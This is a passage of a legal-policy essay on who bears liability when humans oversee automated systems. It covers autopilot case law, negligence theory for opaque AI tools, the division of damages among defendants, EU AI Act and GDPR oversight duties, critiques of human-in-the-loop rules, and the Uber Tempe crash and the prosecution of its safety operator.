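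Elish and Hwang's history of autopilot lawsuits shows how courts applied this division of labour. In Klein v. United States (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The claimant blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. A court ruled similarly in 1981 on a pilot who flew into cloud without using his autopilot. Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot is responsible whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it wrongly or acts on its faulty information.

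Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta (1962) concerned a passenger aircraft that flew into a mountain. The claimant argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. Bendix, the manufacturer, had warned of this risk in its manual. The court held that the design did include a guard, in the sense that it "gave warning of the occurrence of such negligence". In effect, the court accepted a warning in place of a safer switch. Geistfeld's account of current law suggests that a manufacturer would find it harder to win with this argument today.

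Courts don't always blame the pilot. In Nelson v. American Airlines (1968), an autopilot malfunction threw the aircraft into a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger. The jury found for the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict, holding that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, though shifting the burden of proof is milder. In Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because the evidence showed that the autopilot was on and had caused a malfunction when the pilot needed to disengage it.

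Such evidence is rare, since a crash usually destroys it and electronic faults leave fewer traces than mechanical ones. Claimants sometimes argue instead that the machine did not show the pilot what it was doing. The law firm BLG's *The sensor autonomous technology and aviation litigation* (2018) describes a suit over a fatal crash in which the families said the autopilot had entered a mode that weakened the pilot's inputs, and that no indicator warned him.

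Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. A defence lawyer gave the opposite impression after winning a suit over a 1999 crash for the autopilot maker S-Tec. He told AVweb (*Manufacturer Wins in Lawsuit Stemming from 1999 Crash*) that, according to conventional wisdom, product liability cases in general are tough for manufacturers to win. None of the three lawyers gave figures, and Elish and Hwang discuss only a handful of cases, so their history is better evidence of how pilots come to be blamed than of how often it happens.

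### Selbst's argument: errors that nobody can catch

The van's operator could at least have seen the cyclist, but Selbst is more concerned with tools whose errors the user cannot detect. He wants users to still owe reasonable care, because otherwise a professional could shed her duties "by buying a fancier computer". However, he doubts that negligence law can continue to enforce that duty.

Selbst's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of AI. Some systems copy human abilities. If a car's vision system misses a bus, a person can see the mistake. Other systems look for patterns that people can't find, which is why people buy them. If such a tool gives a doctor a rare diagnosis that she had not considered, she has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, a court can't fault her for missing an error that no doctor could have detected.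 Doing so would in effect be strict liability. Selbst concludes that courts must hold such users liable for every error or for none, which leaves no room for a standard of care.

Selbst grants that these errors are foreseeable under the ordinary legal tests, since everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes make mistakes that harm patients. But the doctor can't foresee *which* output will be wrong, and only that knowledge would let her prevent the harm.

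This argument predicts nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone. The doctor escapes liability and the injured patient gets nothing, even though the tool may have reduced injuries overall. Selbst expects a different problem when a car hands control back to its driver. Courts could demand more attention than an average person can sustain, which would make the driver a moral crumple zone, or they could decide that failing to react in time was reasonable. He doesn't predict which.

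Better explanations would help with some errors. Selbst describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because these patients sought help early and received emergency treatment. Doctors who could see how the model used asthma would know to overrule it. If it had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, they would not know whether to overrule it.

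Negligence law usually adapts as people learn how a technology fails. Selbst doubts that it will adapt to AI unaided, because companies keep their systems secret, performance varies with the setting and the technology changes quickly. He acknowledges some contrary evidence from the Duke hospital system, where clinicians who used a sepsis-detection tool developed a sense of how to work with it.

Other lawyers are more confident in the courts. The retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2025), in *AI Tort Liability*, suggests that existing negligence principles may be enough even for AI systems that act on their own. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend those principles gradually, for example to some economic and emotional injuries.

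A more pointed objection is that developers choose the opacity Selbst describes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that they often give up predictability for accuracy and efficiency, and so shouldn't benefit when the result surprises them. It proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement when deciding whether a developer owed an injured person a duty, but still examine breach and causation on the facts. Selbst's uncompensated patient would then have someone to sue, though she would still have to show that the developer had been careless. To judge carelessness, Diamantis (2025) proposes in *Reasonable AI* that courts call an algorithm negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems doing the same work.

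Selbst's argument also fits some tools better than others. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a court filing can look up every case it cites. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented citations are a predictable result of how these models work, so a lawyer can't claim to be surprised by them, and whoever signs the filing is responsible for it. Negligence law works as usual in this case and reaches the user. But the vendor should also foresee any error that the lawyer should. The paper accepts that claims against vendors may become viable, although courts have not settled on a doctrine for them.

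Liability rules are harder to apply to AI agents that carry out long tasks. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that the user may not fully choose the harmful step and the developer may not specifically foresee it. Yao would keep the ordinary rules on defects and warnings where the AI was purely a tool.

### Dividing a $1,000,000 loss

When several parties are at fault, the rules for dividing the loss can matter as much as the rules for finding fault. Suppose the cyclist's loss is $1,000,000 and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the operator, 10% on the delivery company as deployer and 30% on the maker. Assume for now that the operator has no employer or insurer to pay on her behalf and can pay only $50,000 herself.

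*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main rules. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any defendant who is at fault, however small its share.

| Rule | Operator owes | Deployer owes | Maker owes | Cyclist collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
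| Several, all three in the case | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Several, maker absent but its share still counted | $600,000 | $100,000 | nothing | $150,000 |
| Several, maker absent and its share redistributed | $857,143 | $142,857 | nothing | $192,857 |
| Joint and several, all three in the case | up to $1,000,000 | up to $1,000,000 | up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, maker absent | up to $1,000,000 | up to $1,000,000 | nothing | $1,000,000 |

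Under several liability, the cyclist bears whatever part of the operator's share the operator can't pay. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $1,000,000 from the delivery company, which was only 10% at fault. The company could then recover $300,000 from the maker and $50,000 from the operator, but it would bear the remaining $650,000. The usual complaint against the rule is that a defendant can end up paying far more than its share of the fault.

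Some states compromise by imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant with most of the fault. In this example, that defendant is the operator, the only party who can't pay. She would owe the whole sum and the companies would owe only their own shares, so the cyclist would still collect $450,000.

The maker may be absent from the suit because it is bankrupt, because it has settled or because the cyclist couldn't afford to prove a defect. Some courts let the jury assign fault to an absent party, and the cyclist loses that share. If the jury can divide fault only among the parties present, and keeps the six-to-one ratio between the operator and the deployer, the operator's share rises from 60% to about 86%. She owes $257,143 more for the same conduct.

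Real jurors may not keep the proportions the same. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them gave some to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear fault because it isn't a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again. The AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers measured it. That range is too wide to tell how common the effect is, and the users in these stories were not paid overseers. Still, the study suggests that removing one party from the list can harm the others.

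### Who pays, and what stays with the individual

The operator in the van works for a staffing agency. If the agency is vicariously liable for her $600,000 share and has insurance, the cyclist can collect in full under either rule when all three are in the case, so lawyers pursue the defendants with money. Elish and Hwang found that the early autopilot suits typically named the airline, even when people suspected that the autopilot had caused the crash, and courts could fault the pilot while the airline paid.

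A Lawfare article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence* argues that employers who share liability have "strong incentives" to buy insurance and defend their employees. The article is about AI developers, but the reasoning applies equally to overseers. Professionals such as doctors may need their own malpractice insurance.

This protection has gaps. An employer usually isn't vicariously liable for an independent contractor, so a company that hires its overseers as contractors can leave them to pay damages themselves. Someone driving her own partially automated car has no employer, and a serious injury can cost more than her insurance covers. Even when an operator is fully insured, the claimant needs a judgment that she was negligent to hold her employer liable, and that public judgment may hurt her chances of finding another job.

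No employer or insurer can take over an operator's criminal sentence, but a conviction is harder to obtain than a civil judgment. The prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant, as Lawfare explains, needs only to show that her version is more likely than not. If the van's operator had been watching a film after repeated warnings, the prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. Entering information on the company's own tablet looks more like ordinary negligence, which usually isn't enough for a conviction, though a prosecutor might still argue that it was gross negligence.

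Evidence of recklessness is usually easier to find against one person than against a company. Inside a manufacturer, one engineer may have known about the software fault, another may have known that operators were inattentive, and a manager may have approved the schedule, without any of them knowing enough to be reckless. Htin notes that after the Uber crash in Tempe, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety operator. But companies can also be convicted, as Air France and Airbus were, and Geistfeld told NYU Law that prosecutors bring few criminal charges against drivers over car crashes outside drunk-driving cases.

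Disciplinary sanctions also stay with the individual and require less proof. A regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, and a court can sanction a lawyer for filing a chatbot's false citation without asking whether the chatbot was defective. In most American jobs, an employer can dismiss an overseer right after an accident without proving that she was at fault.

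## What do human-oversight laws make the overseer answerable for?

Human-oversight laws require organisations to have a person watch an automated system and correct it when it goes wrong. Most of the legal duties fall on the organisations, but the overseer can still be dismissed, sued or prosecuted. When a law describes what overseers should be able to do, employers and courts can use that description to judge the overseer.

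For example, a large company might use AI software to screen job applications. The software recommends whom to reject, and one of the company's recruiters approves or overrules each recommendation. The EU AI Act treats this as a high-risk use of AI. Under the Act, the firm that develops the software and puts it on the market is the *provider*, and the company that uses it is the *deployer*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

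The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

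Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiments, teaching people about this bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate checks might work better than adding a second crew member did in Skitka's experiments, where the two worked alongside each other.

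The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

Article 14 concerns what the recruiter must be *able* to do, and Article 26 concerns whom the company may choose for the job. Neither orders her to do anything, so if she has the power to overrule the software and never uses it, she hasn't breached either article, though the company may have.

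### Who pays the fines, and from when

Article 99 of the Act sets out its penalties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Fines fall on "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small business, the limit is the lower of the two. Each EU country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

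The recruiter is not an operator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not "separate deployers". A company also remains the deployer when freelancers run the system on its behalf. The guidelines are not binding and concern a different part of the Act, but the definition of a deployer is the same.

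A self-employed recruiter is more exposed, because the definition of a deployer includes individuals who use AI in their work. She would be both deployer and overseer, and a regulator could fine her. If she turned over €100,000 a year and counted as a small business, the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 would be €3,000.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that EU lawmakers rushed through amendments to postpone them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

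It is also unclear how regulators will judge compliance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) says that guidance on what providers and deployers must do will come later. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A company could pass a checklist by showing that it had trained the recruiter, even if she caught none of the software's mistakes.

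### How the company's duties can reach the recruiter

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The company can therefore write "check every recommendation" into the recruiter's job description and dismiss her if she doesn't. The logs it must keep may show how quickly she approved each rejection.

The rules on fines give the company another reason to blame the overseer. When setting a fine, a regulator considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A company that can point to good training and one employee who ignored it has a stronger case for a lower fine than a company whose procedures never worked.

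A professional regulator can also discipline a doctor who approves a diagnostic tool's mistake, whether or not the hospital complied with Article 26.

In a negligence claim, the Act's requirements could help or hurt the overseer. If the company taught the recruiter about automation bias and gave her authority to overrule the software, she will find it hard to argue that she didn't know about the risk or couldn't act on it. If the company did neither, its breach of the Act supports her defence. How much weight a court gives the Act will depend on national law.

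In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of mistake that a court might want to treat differently. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that is easy to reach, as when a recruiter never opens an applicant's CV. They think this is plausibly negligent. In *strong* automation bias, the recruiter reads the CV, sees that the applicant is qualified and rejects him anyway because she assumes the software is more reliable than she is. Their main objection here is that she has handed over a judgment she had a duty to make. A court could also find her careless, since she had seen the contrary evidence.

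Jovchevski and colleagues would not count a mistake as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it. If the company gave the recruiter 2,000 applications in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each. Her failure to read the CVs would then reflect the company's staffing more than her diligence.

Criminal liability would have to come from national law, since Articles 14 and 26 create no offence for an individual overseer. A bad hiring decision is unlikely to lead to a prosecution for negligence. The risk is greater where mistakes can kill, for example if a hospital employee knew that a tool was recommending lethal doses, had the authority to stop it and told no one.

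### The GDPR and laws outside Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, predates the AI Act. It gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in Green 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, which in the hiring example is the company.

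The word "solely" gives the company a reason to employ a recruiter even if she never changes a decision, because her involvement may take the rejections outside Article 22. Regulators have tried to prevent this. European guidance that Green cites requires more than a "token gesture", and the UK regulator warns that a decision can still fall under Article 22 if a human "rubberstamped" it. Some guidance treats decisions as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often, so the recruiter may have to overrule some good recommendations to show that she is reviewing them.

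Under the AI Act, however, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, according to the Commission, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Employing the recruiter therefore doesn't release the company from Article 26.

Outside Europe, laws differ in whom they make responsible. The US aviation rule puts responsibility on the pilot in command. As Green describes it, Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is likely to be high. But the directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements. That official can delay a launch or pay for more staff, which a front-line reviewer usually can't. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government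 decisions that use facial recognition, but that phrase doesn't specify who answers for the review.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green thinks that such rules do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

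1. Oversight rules let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person can correct them.
2. People can't reliably correct them.
3. The rules therefore make flawed algorithms acceptable without making them safe.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to correct it.

The evidence that people are poor at correcting algorithms goes beyond automation bias. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but Green reports that they tend to do so in harmful ways, such as detaining people the algorithm recommended for release. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong answers more. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts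 better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Green uses the 2016 case State v. Loomis to show how oversight makes a flawed tool acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the errors and biases of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the tool's score. Green finds this circular because a tool that may not change any sentences can't improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

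Green's example of shifted blame is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the vendors and the department's leaders, who had chosen to use the system, more responsible than the officers.

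The argument is strongest against rules that require only that a human be present, and weaker as a claim that oversight achieves nothing. People who can't reliably catch errors may still catch some, and Green cites an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. If oversight prevents some harm, the problem is that governments treat it as a sufficient safeguard.

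Green argues that even reliable oversight would reduce the accountability of agency leaders and vendors. But the Detroit case doesn't show that an oversight law caused anyone to shift blame. A police chief can blame detectives without such a law, and the crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 were blamed long before governments wrote rules for AI. An oversight law could make it easier to blame the overseer, but showing that it does would require comparing places with and without one.

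He was also writing before the EU adopted the AI Act. Article 26 meets part of his objection by making the deployer answerable for whether its overseers have the competence and authority they need. A requirement to show that overseers catch errors would be closer to what he wants, but Article 26 doesn't include one.

### The jobs that a human overseer can have

Whether an overseer has failed depends on what she was there to do, which lawmakers often don't specify. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles a human may have in an automated decision. The table applies them to the recruiter.

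| Role | Purpose | What the recruiter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and poor fit with the individual case | Restore an applicant whose CV the software misread |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | Switch the software off when it rejects everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain a rejection to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Spare people from judgment by a machine alone | Consider the applicant as a person |
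| Accountability | Ensure that someone is liable or open to censure | Sign each rejection |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Appear by name in the compliance file |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Take a day to approve a batch |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep her post after the software arrives |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Help applicants with the online form |

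One person can have several of these roles and do well in one but badly in another. A recruiter who writes kind, clear explanations may still miss most of the software's errors.

Crootof and colleagues think a person in the accountability role may legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, such as a doctor whose software only presents information for her to consider. An organisation can also assign responsibility to someone who has no real ability to affect the outcome. Crootof and colleagues call this person a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Hwang. Either person can also be a moral crumple zone.

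A collision at sea in 2017 shows how an organisation can hold a person responsible for a system he did not fully understand. The destroyer USS John S. McCain had a new, error-prone navigation system, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let sailors accidentally transfer steering control between stations. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

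Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, which matches the corrective and resilience roles. A court that treated the recruiter's name in the compliance file as proof of her responsibility would be giving her the role of someone to blame, which the article doesn't assign.

### Which arrangements give the human real influence?

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to classify how much a human can affect the result. They model the whole process as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause and question an outside source, in this case a person. A question is a *real query* if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option to stop the program doesn't count, because stopping produces no output.

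In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries. The person can stop it or let it finish, but can't change its output. In an *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. In an *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring, while one who chooses from several routes is performing an endpoint action. If she works out the destination, timing and stops with the planner, that is an involved interaction. Whatever her job title, the recruiter is performing an endpoint action if she can turn a rejection into an interview, and doing trivial monitoring if she can only halt the process.

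The mathematics leaves out some practical differences. A planner that asks a fixed set of 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle present every combination of answers as one list at the end, which would make it an endpoint action. But a driver who can answer 20 questions can't compare the 2^20 (1,048,576) routes on that list.

Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 of the GDPR as generally ruling out trivial monitoring for significant decisions, and they say people currently understand "meaningful" oversight to mean an endpoint action. Applied to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, their scheme would class a stop button alone as trivial monitoring and the power to reverse an output as an endpoint action. They want the law to encourage involved interaction, partly because intermediate questions show the human what the system is doing.

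An arrangement can also change category in practice. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a human could nominally make the final decision based on an automated score, but the EU's highest court treated the scoring as an automated decision. In the paper's terms, an endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring.

Formal influence is not the same as the ability to prevent harm. A person may answer dozens of real queries without understanding any of them, while someone who can only stop a machine may save a life. Chiodo and colleagues call the role of only stopping the machine "trivial", but they accept that it is crucial for safety.

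They also find a trade-off between how involved the human is and how easily a failure can be traced. When the human and the machine affect each other often, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the failure. If the recruiter only clicks "approve" at the end, her part is easy to identify, although she had little influence. An investigator could therefore find it easiest to blame her when she had the least influence over the outcome.

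### The case for a named person with authority

Defenders of oversight laws argue that a person with the authority to stop a system can prevent harm, and that people affected by a decision need someone who will answer them. Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence for the first point. Its automated system accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

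The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also terrible. But if the reviewers accounted for even part of the gap, removing them for being unreliable would have left more innocent people facing fraud charges.

Second, some people want an explanation or a correction. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law under which a company that uses electronic means to enforce its own claims against customers must publish the name and number of a person who can process complaints. This requirement gives the customer someone to call without making that person liable for the company's decision.

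Similarly, Article 86 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer owes this explanation even if the recruiter writes it.

Both arguments support giving the overseer real authority, but neither requires making her personally liable. If the company disciplines the recruiter for overruling the software too often, she no longer has the authority and support that Article 26 requires, even if her job description says she does.

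## Who was prosecuted after crashes in automated cars?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people. Prosecutors charged its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad. Neither case went to trial and neither defendant went to prison. The term "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez much better than Riad.

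### What the test car detected

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph while Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

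| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle", could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay before braking | |
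| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software had tracked her for more than five seconds without recognizing that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

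Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, it would only slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to have seen the hazard already.

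Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing a system it sold. But a British test centre re-enacted the crash on a track and also found that a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

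### What Vasquez was doing

Video from a camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road during the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

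The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when a driver would normally have begun to scan the straight road. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds.

That margin is narrower than it sounds, since over a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track crashed when they had about three seconds to react. But according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the Tempe police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

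Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the police ignored how much worse people are at supervising a car than at driving one. It adds that the NTSB described this problem well but still blamed Vasquez. This is a good reason not to judge a supervisor by what an ordinary driver would have done, but a weaker excuse for someone who looked away for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

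Vasquez disputed the evidence about her phone. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been looking at the tablet that operators used to log events. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes.

Her lawyers gave a different account in a court motion, according to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* They said the phone by her knee was her work phone, which Uber let operators use for messages on the road. They said her personal phone was on the passenger seat and she was only listening to the show, through an earpiece that Uber allowed. Phoenix New Times points out that this doesn't fully explain why she kept looking down. Their account also contradicts what she had told the NTSB about where the phones were.

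No trial settled whether she was reading messages from her employer or watching television. She wasn't watching the road on either account, but she would deserve less blame if she was reading messages from work.

### What Uber controlled

Uber at first put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person. The company said a new tablet had made logging simple enough, and that the change let it run more cars. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies would typically wait until their software was more mature before sending operators out alone. Skitka's experiments give some reason to doubt that a second person would have caught the software's error, but a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed if Vasquez was watching a show.

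Supervisors could have noticed too, because the cameras recorded every trip, but they rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew its rule was not working reliably. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

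Wired reports that Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed executives and company lawyers five days before the crash and urged them to put a second operator back in each car.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice.

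A finding of "probable cause" by the board doesn't assign fault or legal liability. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company than the formal finding did. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

### Why only Vasquez faced charges

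The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide on charges. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the case back and recommended that the police have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

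Without Polk's reasons, it is impossible to tell whether she thought the evidence against Uber was weak or that no Arizona offence covered what it had done. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report on Uber's safety culture.

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. She faced four to eight years in prison. Allister Adel, then the county attorney, presented the case as one of distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance" (Engadget's *Uber backup driver charged with negligent homicide in self-driving accident*).

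Vasquez's lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued the jurors should have heard about the NTSB's criticisms of Uber, and about an insider who had phoned the lead detective to say that focusing on Vasquez ignored the larger problem. They also said a detective had told the jurors he "never really considered the effect of automation" and had judged her by what people would expect of most drivers. If so, he told them nothing about whether supervising a car is harder than driving one. A judge denied the request, ABC15 reports.

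On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The judge left open whether the offence was a felony, and said it would become a misdemeanour only if she completed her sentence (ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge*).

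### Did Vasquez deserve to be punished?

There is a strong case that she did. Uber was testing an unfinished system that everyone expected to make mistakes, and her job was to catch them. She had trained for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that imitated jaywalkers. She could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber banned phone use on the road and could dismiss operators for it. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test.

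The timing of the show also counts against Vasquez. It began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so if she was watching it, she had decided to before she had supervised anything that night, not after a long, boring shift had worn down her attention. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo with his phone at work, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. "That's like going above and beyond not doing your job," he told Wired.

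The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as deliberate but also as a "typical effect of automation complacency". Both can be true. She had completed the route more than 70 times, and someone who has seen a car cope that often may well choose to look away. Her distraction was still deliberate, though complacency helps explain it and may reduce her blame.

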